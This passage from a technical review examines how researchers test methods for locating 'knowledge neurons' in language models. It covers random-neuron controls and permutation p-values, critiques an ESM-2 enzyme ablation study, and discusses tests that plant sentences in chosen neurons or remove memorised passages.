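Here $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are BERT's vectors for the old and new answers. The researchers then made the same edit to an equal number of random neurons.

| | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's answer changed | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| The new answer came first | 34.4% | 0.0% |

With ten facts for each of 34 relations, these percentages mean that editing the knowledge neurons changed BERT's answer for 165 of 340 facts and produced the intended new answer for 117. In the other 48 cases, BERT switched to a different wrong word. Editing random neurons changed 16 answers and never produced the intended one. The random edits did have some effect, raising perplexity on other prompts for the same relation by 10.1.

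The gap is large, but the knowledge neurons had an advantage. A neuron adds $h_i v_i$ to the layer's output, so the edit changes that output by $h_i(8e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$. For a neuron with an activation of 2, this adds 16 times the new answer's vector. For a neuron at 0.02 it adds only 0.16 times that vector, and for a neuron with a slightly negative activation it pushes BERT away from the new answer. Integrated gradients multiplies by the activation, so it rarely selects neurons near zero, but most neurons in a random draw from BERT will be near zero. The experiment shows that editing four arbitrary neurons is not enough, but it does not rule out that editing four arbitrary neurons that are active on the prompt would be.

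A neuron's layer could also contribute to the difference between knowledge neurons and random ones. Most of the knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers, where few layers remain before the output. The paper doesn't specify which layers the random neurons came from. A stronger control would use random neurons from the same layers as the knowledge neurons, with similar activations on the same prompt.

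### How many random sets are enough?

Suppose that a selection method is no better than a lottery. The selected set is then just one more random draw. If a researcher compares it with $R$ random sets, there are $R+1$ sets in all, and the selected one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If $b$ of the random sets have an effect at least as large, the probability of the selected set ranking that high by luck is

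$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+R}.$$

For example, suppose that removing four selected neurons lowers the probability of "Dublin" by 0.12. If none of 19 random sets lowers it that much, $p = 1/20 = 0.05$. If one of them lowers it by 0.13, $p = 2/20 = 0.10$. The number of draws limits how small $p$ can be, even when the selected set beats every random one:

| Random sets | Smallest possible $p$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
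| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.03 |
| 250 | 0.004 |

The 1 in the numerator and the denominator counts the selected set itself. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages leave it out, which typically makes $p$ too small by about $1/R$ and can make it exactly zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under certain conditions, including that no draw repeats another draw or the selected set. Repeats are unlikely with neurons, because BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons form about 77 quadrillion different sets of four.

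Testing many facts separately requires more random draws. With 100 facts, a simple correction for multiple tests requires $p$ to be at most 0.0005 for each fact, which takes at least 1,999 random sets per fact. A researcher who only wants to know whether the method works on average can pool the facts and use far fewer sets.

Many papers instead report the mean and standard deviation of the random results, and point out that the selected set's result is many standard deviations from the mean. This is reasonable if the random results follow a bell curve, but in removal tests they often don't. Removing most random sets has almost no effect, but on rare occasions a set contains a critical unit. In the Llama model that Ji and colleagues tested, only about one in 150 random sets of 90 units would include any of the critical units. Nineteen draws would probably miss all of them, and the standard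 deviation would then be misleadingly small.

### Random sets and test questions are separate samples

A result can vary with the random neurons drawn and the questions asked. A large sample of one doesn't make up for a small sample of the other.

Vankadaru and colleagues report both kinds of variation. Their probe accuracy curves show the range that contains the middle 90% of random sets. They also resampled the test examples and found, for one model, a 95% confidence interval of 0.803 to 0.814 for the probe's score. This interval is narrow because there are roughly 21,000 examples, and it doesn't measure how much random sets differ from one another.

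*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares targeted ablation with matched random ablation using paired t-tests over 100 examples. This kind of test treats the examples as the sample, so with only one random set, a tiny $p$ shows that the selected neurons matter more than those random neurons, and would probably still do so on new examples. It doesn't show that they would matter more than a second random set. With one random set, the ranking formula would still give 0.5 even with 10,000 examples.

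Conversely, if a researcher compares a selected set of neurons with 250 random sets on only ten prompts, the selected set may be unusual on those prompts but ordinary on the next ten, particularly if the researcher also used those prompts to select it. A simple solution is to average each set's effect over many new prompts, rank the sets by these averages, and resample the prompts to check whether the ranking is stable.

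Dai's group doesn't specify whether it drew new random neurons for each of the 340 facts in the fact-updating test or used the same ones every time. If it drew new ones, it sampled both facts and random sets widely, and luck can't explain the gap, but if it reused them, the comparison involved only one draw.

### Choosing random neurons that resemble the selected ones

Neurons drawn at random from the whole network differ from the selected ones in several ways, and any of these differences might explain a gap between the two groups. Drawing random neurons that match the selected ones on a property rules out that property as an explanation.

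Matching by layer controls for the possibility that the method has merely found an influential layer. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) show in *NeuroActiSep* how much the choice of control can matter. They ranked feed-forward neurons by how much their behaviour differed just before true and false answers, and trained probes on the top few thousand. They then compared these probes with probes trained on other sets of the same size. The table gives each probe's AUROC.

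| Neurons given to the probe | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random, average of 50 sets | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Low-ranked but highly variable | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Bottom-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

Random neurons did slightly better than the selected ones in all three models. Comparing only the top and bottom of the ranking would have hidden this and made selection look very effective. The bottom of a ranking isn't a neutral baseline, because the method deliberately puts the least informative neurons there. The selected neurons probably did worse because they duplicated one another. The method scored each neuron separately and chose mostly from the upper layers, while the random sets covered every layer. Wang and colleagues used a method that chooses neurons jointly and is unlikely to keep duplicates, which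 may be partly why their selected sets did better.

Derogar Odolou and colleagues then tested sets of 4 to 256 neurons. At each size, they drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model and at every size, most clearly in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they beat it in sets of up to 64 neurons in Mistral and up to 128 in Llama, but at no size in Qwen. So the method finds more informative neurons within a layer, at least for some questions. The difference from the earlier result may not be due to matching the number of neurons per layer, because the sets were also much smaller.

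Ranking the selected set against these 250 random sets could have given a $p$-value as low as 0.004. The paper instead reports the random sets' mean and standard deviation, and beating their average is a much weaker result than beating all 250.

Matching random neurons by type matters when a method can choose from both attention and feed-forward units. If the method chooses mostly value neurons, comparing them with a random sample of mostly feed-forward neurons doesn't show whether it has found special neurons or just a sensitive part of the network. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) therefore compares its syntax neurons with random units from the same components, using five random seeds. Ji and colleagues also used random units from the same kinds of module, and report that neither these, nor much larger random sets, nor units with unusually large weights reproduced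 the collapse.

Matching by activation size rules out the explanation that silencing any highly active unit would have the same effect. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of control to study how often a model corrects itself after researchers push its activations off course. The units are sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. Ablating 26 features linked to self-correction lowered the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating 26 random features that were active about as often and as strongly raised it slightly, to 4.2%. The researchers used the same prompts and random seeds in each case, which removes some noise, but they drew only three random sets. Similar matching would help with the suspected outliers in the language-network experiment.

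An intervention can change some neurons' activations more than others, even when those activations were similar to begin with. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem. The researchers selected neurons whose activations on one language overlapped little with those on the others, then replaced each neuron's activation on its own language with its average on the other languages. This necessarily changes the selected neurons' activations a lot, because they were chosen for that separation. Most random neurons behave similarly across languages, so the same replacement would barely change their activations. Intervening on the selected neurons could therefore do more damage just because it changes their activations more.

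To rule this out, the researchers drew random neurons from outside the selected sets, matching the number selected in each layer. They shifted these neurons by as many standard deviations as the selected ones, on average between 1.6 and 2.2 depending on the language. Averaged over seven languages in Llama 3.1 8B, changing the selected neurons raised the model's loss on their own language by 1.198, compared with 0.013 for the random neurons. The loss is the negative log probability of the correct token, so this probability typically fell to less than a third of its original value when the selected neurons were changed, and by about 1% when the random ones were. Changing the random neurons also raised the loss on other languages by 0.013, while changing the selected neurons raised it by only 0.006. Results were similar in a smaller model.

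With three random sets per language, $p$ can't go below 0.25 for any single language. But if the selected neurons raised the loss more than all three random sets in each of the seven languages, and the languages were independent, the probability of this by chance would be $(1/4)^7$, or about 1 in 16,000. Having only three draws is a minor weakness when the effect is this large and consistent. Chinese is the exception, with only 27 selected neurons and a rise in loss of 0.009, compared with 0.001 for random neurons.

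The control matches shifts in standard deviations, so the absolute shifts can still differ. A shift of two standard deviations moves a neuron by 0.2 if its standard deviation is 0.1, but by 2 if its standard deviation is 1. The change in the layer's output also depends on the length of $v_i$. This is less of a concern because larger absolute shifts don't necessarily do more harm. When the researchers in the same study selected an equal number of neurons by a measure that favours large absolute differences between languages, the damage was 0.62, about half as much as with the original selection.

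Random neurons can also be matched too closely. If they must have the same layer, activation and gradient as the selected neurons, they will have nearly the same influence on the answer, and the comparison will show little difference even if the selection method works perfectly. Matching on activation makes sense when testing whether the selected neurons matter for reasons other than being active, but not when testing whether the most active neurons matter. Neurons with extreme values may also have no close matches to draw from.

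### Random neurons and chance level

Chance level, the score for ignoring the input, can be far from the random baseline. In the *NeuroActiSep* experiment, chance was 0.5, and the bottom-ranked neurons scored close to that. Random neurons scored between 0.753 and 0.829, so they carried a lot of information. Selected neurons could therefore still carry information even if they didn't beat the random ones.

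In a retention test with four answer options, guessing gives 25%. If the selected neurons score 27% and random ones 24%, the selected neurons may be better than the random ones, but they preserve almost nothing. If they score 60% and random ones 59%, both sets preserve a good deal and selection has added little. A researcher needs to compare the selected neurons with both guessing and random neurons to tell these cases apart.

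Accuracy can also fall below chance. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had lost all its knowledge but could still pick a letter would score about 25%. The models that Ji and colleagues damaged scored zero, which suggests that they had stopped giving usable answers. Qwen3-8B seems to have failed to produce answers rather than lost everything it knew, because its accuracy fell to zero on all four tests while its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 after random removal.

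### What a win over random neurons leaves open

Beating random neurons doesn't show that a set is the best one. A set of four BERT neurons that beats 250 random sets is probably in the top 1% or so, but even the top 0.4% contains about 300 trillion sets. Comparing the set with those chosen by other selection methods is a harder test.

Beating random neurons also doesn't show that the set is the only one that works. Vankadaru and colleagues selected the 50 most informative neurons at different token positions and found that two sets typically shared no more than about three neurons. This overlap was more than chance would give, and the overall pattern of activations was very similar at the different positions. Many different sets can carry the same information, and each might beat random neurons.

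Doing better than random neurons doesn't show that the chosen neurons are specific to a fact either. The critical units that Ji's group found did far better than random ones on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual questions. A set of neurons that supports every answer will do better than random neurons on a question about Dublin, and only a control that tests the same neurons on other questions would reveal that they aren't specific to it.

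Finally, neurons that have more effect than random ones may still not store the fact. When Dai and colleagues replaced an answer, they added a large multiple of the new word's vector to neurons that were active on the prompt. This could make BERT output the new word even if the old fact was stored in an earlier layer and these neurons only helped pass it on. Random neurons would fail whether or not the chosen neurons stored the fact, because few random neurons are active enough to pass on the new word.

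## What did the protein language model experiment show?

In *Identification of Knowledge Neurons in Protein Language Models*, Nori, Singireddy and Ten Have (2023) compared activation, integrated gradients and random selection in a retention test. Both selection methods beat random selection at every size, and the researchers concluded that both find knowledge neurons. But the results could be explained at least as well by most of the cut-down models giving nearly the same answer to every question.

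### The design

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. ESM-2, a family of protein language models from Meta AI, learned by filling in masked amino acids, much as BERT learned by filling in masked words. Nori and colleagues further trained the 8-million-parameter version to sort enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, into six classes by type of reaction. They used 11,731 labelled enzyme sequences from the Protein Data Bank, training on a random 80% and testing on the other 20% (about 2,346). The full model classified 91.31% of the test sequences correctly.

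The researchers expected this task to suit knowledge neurons because enzymes of one class often share motifs, short stretches of amino acids that a neuron might learn to recognise. They also expected the task to need only part of what ESM-2 had learned. However, they trained the whole model on the enzyme labels, so the experiment can't distinguish what a neuron had already learned about proteins in general from what it learned during this training.

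They looked for knowledge neurons among the query, key and value neurons. This version of ESM-2 has six layers with 320 neurons of each type, for a total of 5,760. For each method, they kept 50%, 25%, 10% or 1% (about 58) of these neurons and ablated the rest by setting their weights and biases to zero. The feed-forward networks stayed intact, so even the smallest model kept about three quarters of the weights in its layers.

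For activation-based selection, the researchers ranked neurons by the average size of their activations on the test set. For integrated gradients, they scaled each neuron's weights, rather than its activation, from zero to their trained values, then averaged the scores over the neuron's weights and the test set.

The protein language model paper incorrectly states that Dai and colleagues had already shown that a network of only knowledge neurons does better than a random subset of the same size. Dai's group did not run that test, and used random neurons only when rewriting facts. The test of keeping only the knowledge neurons was therefore new, and the earlier BERT results don't support its findings.

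### The results and the researchers' reading

The table gives each model's accuracy on the test set.

| Neurons kept | Random | Activation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9131 | 0.9131 | 0.9131 |
| 50% | 0.1798 | 0.2850 | 0.3550 |
| 25% | 0.0878 | 0.2842 | 0.3122 |
| 10% | 0.1866 | 0.2889 | 0.2890 |
| 1% | 0.1866 | 0.2965 | 0.2965 |

Nori and colleagues concluded that many query, key and value neurons must be important, because accuracy fell so far even with half the neurons left. Because both methods beat random selection, they also concluded that some neurons must matter more than others, and that these are the knowledge neurons. Integrated gradients did best at 50% and 25%, and they suggest that the two methods select the same neurons when only a few are chosen.

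They also mapped where the kept neurons were. At 50%, both methods had dropped many value neurons, while random selection had dropped all types evenly. At 1%, the only visible survivors were key neurons. The researchers concluded that key neurons matter most, and suggested that these neurons capture enzyme motifs and that longer key vectors might improve the model. (Lengthening the keys would mean lengthening the queries too, since attention takes the dot product of the two.)

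Some of the results are hard to reconcile with this reading. With activation-based selection, accuracy rises from 0.2842 to 0.2965 as the share of kept neurons falls from 25% to 1%. If those neurons held knowledge about enzymes, discarding 24 out of every 25 shouldn't help. The results at 10% also cast doubt on the idea of a consensus, because the researchers describe the two methods as choosing visibly different types of neuron, yet the accuracies are almost the same, at 0.2889 and 0.2890. One more correct answer out of 2,346 adds 0.0004, so these can't both be exact accuracies on the same test set. A better choice of neurons can't explain a difference this small, though a rounding error or an average over batches could.

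### What would guessing score?

Nori and colleagues state that the six classes were roughly equal in size. Chance level would then be about 1/6, or 0.167. By that standard, random selection at 50%, 10% and 1% is close to chance, and both selection methods are clearly above it. Integrated gradients at 50% preserves about a quarter of the full model's advantage over chance:

$$\frac{0.3550-0.167}{0.9131-0.167}\approx 0.25$$

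The random result at 25% doesn't fit equal classes, though. With 2,346 test sequences, guessing would rarely score more than 0.015 away from 0.167, and 0.0878 is about five times that far away. A model would have to be systematically wrong to score so low. If the classes differ in size, a simpler explanation is that the damaged model mostly answers with a rare class, which would give it a score close to that class's share of the test set.

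In current counts from RCSB PDB, which provides access to the Protein Data Bank, hydrolases make up 41% of the protein entries in these six classes, transferases 30% and ligases only 3%. These figures don't prove that the classes in the experiment were unequal, because the researchers may have balanced their sample and the archive has changed since 2023. The similarity between the 30% for transferases and the score of 0.2965 is also weak evidence of a connection, since any of the six classes could have come close by chance.

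The repeated scores are better evidence, because models that vary their answers seldom get exactly the same number right, while models that give every sequence the same class always do. Random selection scored 0.1866 at both 10% and 1%, and both selection methods scored 0.2965 at 1%. If 0.2965 is the share of one class, chance level is at least 0.2965, and activation-based selection never beats it. Integrated gradients beats it by about 137 test sequences at 50% and by about 37 at 25%, though the smaller margin could be luck. This reading is an inference, since the paper gives neither the class sizes nor each model's answers.

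### Attention with no values to carry

The way attention works gives a more specific reason to expect identical scores. An attention module passes its weighted sum of value vectors through an output matrix. If $a_{AB}$ is the weight that position A gives to position B, the output at A is

$$\text{out}_A = W_O\sum_B a_{AB}\,v_B + b_O .$$

Queries and keys appear only in the weights $a_{AB}$. If no value neuron survives, every $v_B$ is a vector of zeros, and the weighted sum is zero whatever the weights are. The module then adds only the constant $b_O$ to the residual stream for every protein, so the surviving key neurons can't affect the output.

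The same conclusion holds if the ablation left the value biases in place. Every position would then have the same value vector $b_V$, and since attention weights sum to one, the weighted average would also be $b_V$.

Without attention, no information moves between positions, so the classifier can use only what is at the positions it reads. According to the documentation in Hugging Face's *ESM*, the standard classifier for this model uses a pooled output, which comes from the first token. In Hugging Face's *tRNAPointer / modeling_esm.py*, a modified copy of the standard implementation, the classifier takes only the vector at the start marker, which is the same for every protein. If no information from the amino acids can reach that marker, the model must give every protein the same class, and its accuracy is that class's share of the test set.

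Nori and colleagues probably used this library, because they call the attention modules by their name in its code. But they describe their classifier only as a linear layer on top of the encoder, so it may have differed from the library's. If it averaged over all positions, the model's predictions could still depend on how many of each amino acid a protein contained. Each position's vector would depend only on the amino acid there, so two proteins with the same amino acids in a different order would get the same prediction. Such a model could score above chance even with six equal classes, but it too would score the same whichever key neurons remained.

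Either way, missing value neurons would explain why both methods scored exactly 0.2965, even if the methods did not agree on which neurons hold knowledge. The weak point is the premise that no value neuron survived. The evidence for it is a heatmap in which each cell averages 200 neighbouring neurons, so a single survivor would give its cell a value of 0.005, which looks the same as zero. If a few value neurons did survive, attention could still carry a little information, and the identical scores would need another explanation, such as a damaged model that still defaults to one class.

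Key neurons can affect the output of attention only if query and value neurons are also present. If every query vector is zero, so is every dot product, and the softmax gives all positions equal weight regardless of the keys. The researchers describe the 1% models as having only key neurons visibly remaining, which fits badly with their conclusion that these neurons are the most important.

The random baseline at 1% has a similar problem. Each layer of this model has 20 attention heads, which compute attention separately, each with 16 query, 16 key and 16 value neurons. A kept key neuron can influence the output only if a matching query neuron and at least one value neuron in the same head are also kept. ESM-2 encodes position by mixing entries in pairs, so either of two query neurons can serve as the match, and at least one of them is kept in about 2% of cases. At least one of the head's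 16 value neurons is kept in about 15% of cases. Both conditions hold for roughly three in a thousand kept key neurons. A random 1% set has only about 19 key neurons, so most such sets would contain none that can influence the output.

So at 1%, the gap between 0.2965 and 0.1866 may show only that the damaged models defaulted to different classes.

### Better neurons or a better mix of types?

Both methods still kept some value neurons at 50%, so a complete lack of them can't explain the results there. The difference from random selection may instead come from the mix of neuron types they kept. Suppose a method keeps 1,200 of the 1,920 key neurons, 1,200 of the query neurons and 480 of the value neurons, a total of 2,880 or exactly half, and picks at random within each type. An entry contributes to the dot product only if both its query and key neurons are kept. Ignoring the mixing of pairs,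 this happens for $0.625^2$ or 39% of entries, compared with $0.5^2$ or 25% under plain random selection. The method therefore preserves more of the attention pattern than plain random selection does, even though it uses no information about individual neurons.

Removing a value vector entirely may also do less harm than removing half of it, because a half-deleted vector feeds distorted content into later layers, while a missing one feeds in nothing. Li and Janson's work on ablation suggests that such false information can account for much of the damage. But having fewer value neurons also means less useful content, so the mix of neuron types could help or hurt. A random baseline with the same numbers of query, key and value neurons in each layer would measure the mix's effect directly. If it also scored about 0.355, the integrated-gradients scores would have contributed nothing beyond the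 mix.

Another weakness is that the experiment used only one random set of neurons at each size. Selecting neurons on the test set is a problem mainly for integrated gradients, because activation scores don't use the correct classes. Some of the lead integrated gradients has over activation at 50% and 25% could therefore come from using the test labels. The effect is probably small, because each score is an average over more than two thousand sequences.

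### Do key neurons matter most?

Ranking different types of neuron together by activation size is questionable. If the weights and biases of every key neuron were doubled and those of every query neuron halved, the dot products and the model's answers would stay the same, but key neurons would move up the ranking. Doubling the values and halving the output matrix that multiplies them would likewise move value neurons up without changing the answers. Keys may therefore rank above values because of the scale on which the model represents them.

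Language models tend to have larger activations in some types of neuron than in others. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) found in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules Are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* that extremely large entries appear in queries and keys but not in values, and that these entries matter for using information in the prompt rather than for retrieving knowledge from the model's weights. Nobody in these studies checked whether ESM-2 has the same pattern. If it does, ranking neurons by activation size would drop value neurons for a reason unrelated to enzymes.

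Integrated gradients isn't sensitive to this kind of rescaling, so its tendency to select keys would be more interesting if Nori's group had made clear how they computed and ranked the scores. They write in one passage that a knowledge neuron has a low integrated-gradients value, and in another that a neuron with a large effect on the output is a knowledge neuron. They also cite the Captum page for methods that explain a neuron's activation rather than the model's answer. Averaging signed scores also lets a neuron's positive and negative effects cancel, so a neuron that helps with half of the enzyme classes and hurts the others could score near zero.

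The paper also describes the maps inconsistently. According to the main text, in the 10% models integrated gradients selects neurons in all layers, while activation selects mostly keys and queries. According to the caption, activation is the method that selects neurons in all layers, and integrated gradients selects mainly value neurons. The case for key neurons depends on these maps, and the paper doesn't report how many neurons of each type survive.

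### Later work on protein models

The closest later experiment is in *Induction Meets Biology*, by Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026). They studied how two newer protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill in a masked amino acid when a similar stretch of sequence occurs elsewhere in the protein. They ranked feed-forward neurons by integrated gradients and kept only the top few percent in each layer, along with the attention heads that mattered for the task.

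Their test avoids most of the problems in the enzyme experiment. They selected neurons on 500 sequences, evaluated them on another 500, and repeated the whole procedure five times with different samples. Instead of zeroing the other neurons, they gave them the activations from an altered protein in which the helpful repeat no longer matched. They also measured performance on a scale with a proper floor:

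$$F = \frac{\text{score with the kept parts}-\text{score with nothing kept}}{\text{score of the full model}-\text{score with nothing kept}}$$

The experiment measured performance as the average log probability of the correct amino acid. Keeping 2.8% of the neurons in each layer preserved about 80% of full performance in ESM-3, while ESM-C needed 7.6%. So a small share of neurons can preserve most of a protein model's performance on one task, at least when the important attention heads stay intact. The mix of neuron types can't explain the result, because all the ranked neurons were of one type and each layer kept the same share.

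The repeated runs also showed that such selections are unstable. Of the 9,461 neurons selected at least once in ESM-3, only 3,394 were selected in four or more of the five runs. In ESM-C, it was 3,510 out of 19,233. Nori and colleagues report only one selection per method, so their results don't show how many of their knowledge neurons would be selected again with another sample of enzymes. The main analysis by Pomerants and colleagues doesn't compare the selected neurons with random neurons from the same layers, so it shows that the selected neurons are nearly enough, but not how much the ranking contributed.

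*Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) gives every neuron in three ESM-2 models of different sizes a written label describing what it responds to. One neuron, for example, is labelled as strongly active on proteins with tryptophan synthase activity, a specific enzyme function. Such a label doesn't show that the model needs the neuron to classify the enzyme.

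*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) compares ways of detecting biological features in the same 8-million-parameter model. For active sites, the places where an enzyme's reaction happens, feed-forward neurons scored 0.704, sparse autoencoder features 0.667 and the residual stream 0.721. The feed-forward neurons that Nori's group left out of its search therefore carry some information relevant to enzymes.

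### Controls that would settle the matter

The easiest control is to ablate all 5,760 query, key and value neurons and measure accuracy again. If this model also scores 0.2965, the 58 neurons left in the 1% models contributed nothing to accuracy. The researchers should also publish the class sizes, the number of neurons of each type left in each head, and how often each model predicted each class. The prediction counts would show whether a model put all 2,346 sequences in one class.

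Testing on shuffled proteins would show whether the model uses motifs or only amino acid counts, because shuffling destroys the motifs but leaves the counts unchanged. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), which studies how this same small ESM-2 model predicts the first amino acid of a protein, includes 20 real proteins and 20 shuffled sequences with matching composition. If a cut-down model classifies shuffled enzymes as accurately as real ones, it isn't using motifs.

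For the 50% and 25% models, the comparison should use many random sets with the same number of neurons of each type in each layer, and all neurons should be chosen using separate data. Closely related proteins should stay on the same side of the split, because a random split can put nearly identical enzymes on both sides. Replacing activations with their average instead of zero would show how much of the fall from 0.91 is due to the harshness of zeroing them.

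The claim about key neurons needs a different test that leaves every query and value neuron in place, so that the chosen keys can influence the answer. A researcher could keep the top 10% of key neurons, ablate the other keys, and compare the result with those from many random sets of 10% of the keys from the same layers. If the model classified enzymes clearly better with the chosen keys than with the random ones, that would be evidence that the method had found key neurons that matter for this task.

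## Do the methods succeed when the true location is known?

The methods succeed in part. When researchers train a new sentence into neurons they have chosen, integrated gradients and activation both find many more of those neurons than random guessing does, but most of the neurons they select are still not among the chosen ones. Integrated gradients usually does better than activation, though not in every model. Researchers disagree about how much knowing the location helps them remove information.

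### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

To create cases with a known location, Chang and colleagues took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four models whose training data was older than that. For each sentence they went through these steps:

1. Start from a fresh copy of the model.
2. Pick 1% or 0.1% of all the feed-forward output vectors $v_i$ at random.
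3. Train only those vectors, and no other weights, until the loss on the sentence falls below 0.05, which means that the model typically gives each correct token a probability of about 95%.
4. Run a selection method on the sentence and compare its list with the chosen neurons.

All other weights stay fixed, so the new sentence can only be stored in the chosen vectors. Success is measured by recall, the share of planted neurons that appear on the method's list. Each method lists the same percentage of neurons in every layer.

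| Model | Neurons planted | Neurons listed | Integrated gradients | Activation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1% | 1% | 20.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1% | 1% | 12.8% | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-2 (328 sentences) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 84.1% | 52.7% | 0.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 30.2% | 52.5% | 0.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 39.6% | 59.5% | 0.5% |

The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so 1% is about 369. Of these, integrated gradients found about 76, activation found 11 and random guessing found 4. This is strong evidence that integrated gradients detects a real signal, but four out of five neurons on its list were wrong.

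The order reverses in the last two rows. Each layer of Pythia 6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI, has 16,384 neurons, of which about 16 held the planted sentence. Each method listed 82 neurons per layer. The activation list included about ten of the 16, and the integrated gradients list included six or seven. Because the lists were five times as long as the planted set, they could be at most 20% correct, and the activation list was about 12% correct.

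The way the sentence gets into the weights may explain part of this reversal. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at token $t$, the gradient for one output vector is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i}=\sum_t h_{i,t}\,g_t .$$

If a neuron is inactive throughout the sentence, its gradient is zero and its $v_i$ doesn't change, although it still counts as planted. If it is active, training changes its $v_i$ and often makes it longer. Chang's group used the norm-weighted activation score, so this lengthening can move planted neurons up the ranking. Because only 0.1% of the vectors can be trained, each has to change more, which would raise the planted neurons' scores further. Ordinary facts don't make a few vectors stand out in this way, because every vector in the model has been trained. The test may therefore overstate how well activation finds ordinary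 facts.

The same equation shows why even a perfect method might not reach 100%. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the chosen vectors may contribute nothing, and they planted sentences in only 0.1% of the vectors partly to make this less likely.

They also ranked all neurons in the network together, and recall generally fell. For integrated gradients in GPT-2, with the sentence planted in 1% of neurons and 1% listed, it fell from 20.5% to 10.3%. Every method scored neurons in the bottom layers highest and listed hardly any from the upper layers, even though the researchers had planted the sentences in random neurons across all layers. A cluster of high-scoring neurons in a few layers is therefore weak evidence that a model stores a fact there.

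### Learning which neurons to keep

The two methods that did best overall don't score neurons at all in the usual sense. Slimming and Hard Concrete, which Chang's group adapted from research on shrinking networks, give every neuron an adjustable switch $m_i$ and replace its activation with $m_i h_i$. The model's own weights stay fixed. The program then trains the switches to keep the sentence while turning off as much of the network as possible. For Slimming, it minimises

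$$\ell(m)+\lambda\sum_i m_i ,$$

where $\ell(m)$ is the loss on the sentence with the switches in place and $\lambda$ sets the price of leaving a neuron on. All switches start at 1 and can take any value from 0 to 1. The neurons with the highest values at the end make up the list. Hard Concrete adds random noise to the switches during training and charges for the expected number that are not fully off, which pushes each switch towards on or off.

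With 0.1% planted and 0.1% listed in GPT-2, Slimming and Hard Concrete had only slightly higher recall than integrated gradients (59.2% and 58.3%, against 53.3%), while activation had 11.1%. The lead was larger in bigger models. When Chang and colleagues ranked all neurons in Pythia 6.9B together, with 1% planted and 1% listed, Slimming found 35.0% and integrated gradients 8.9%. The two learned methods are also faster than integrated gradients. For one passage in that model, Slimming took about 12 seconds, Hard Concrete a minute and integrated gradients 43 minutes. Activation took 0.3 seconds. But the results of both learned methods depend heavily on settings such as $\lambda$ and the learning rate.

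A learned mask resembles a retention test, since it is trained to keep a small set of neurons that is enough to produce the sentence. If either of two neurons would be enough, the smallest set contains only one of them. Removing that neuron leaves the sentence intact, because the other can still produce it.

### Deleting text that a model memorised by itself

Chang and colleagues ran a second test on passages that models had memorised during their original training. They collected 505 for each Pythia model by searching its training data, and 105 for GPT-2 XL, mostly by hand, including famous poems, speeches and lists. Nobody knows where these passages are stored, so the researchers used a removal test. They zeroed the neurons a method had selected for one passage, in every layer except the lowest. They gave the model the start of the passage and counted how many of the following tokens it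 predicted correctly when given the true text up to each one. With the same neurons zeroed, they repeated the count on the other memorised passages, which should have been unaffected.

The intact Pythia 6.9B got 99.7% of the tokens right. The table shows how many percentage points this accuracy fell after 0.5% of the neurons, about 2,500 in total, were removed.

| Selection method | Fall on the target passage | Fall on other memorised passages |
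|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activation | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Integrated gradients did modestly better than activation on the target passage and much less harm to other passages. The neurons it selected mattered 6.6 times as much to the target as to other passages, compared with 3.3 times for activation. This agrees with the BERT results, where activation mostly selected neurons that were active on every input.

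Hard Concrete erased the most and also did the most harm to other passages, but comparing the methods when each removes the same number of neurons is misleading. Removing only Hard Concrete's top 0.1% cut accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other passages, about the same as removing the top 0.5% from integrated gradients. In Pythia 2.8B, a similar comparison favours integrated gradients. Integrated gradients therefore does less harm to other passages partly, but not only, because it erases less of the target.

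The researchers selected and tested neurons on the same passage, so this test is circular in the same way as the original BERT experiment. The circularity matters less for verbatim text, which has only one wording. But the learned masks were trained on almost the same quantity that the test measures, so their lead in the planting test is better evidence than their lead here.

The other passages whose recall was impaired were often related to the target. Removing the neurons for one mailing address impaired recall of other addresses, and the same happened among quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Removing one small set of neurons in GPT-2 XL affected recall of both the order of the planets and the order of the zodiac signs. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods fail to separate such passages or the model uses the same neurons for them. We can't tell which from a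 removal test unless we know the true location.

They also tested whether a passage is stored in one layer. In GPT-2 XL, they compared zeroing 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers with zeroing the same total number in a single layer. Zeroing neurons across layers damaged the target passage more than zeroing them in any single layer except the lowest, where doing so damaged all passages. This is fairly good evidence that the memory is spread across layers, because although later layers can sometimes make up for damage to a single layer, they could hardly do so if the passage were stored only there.

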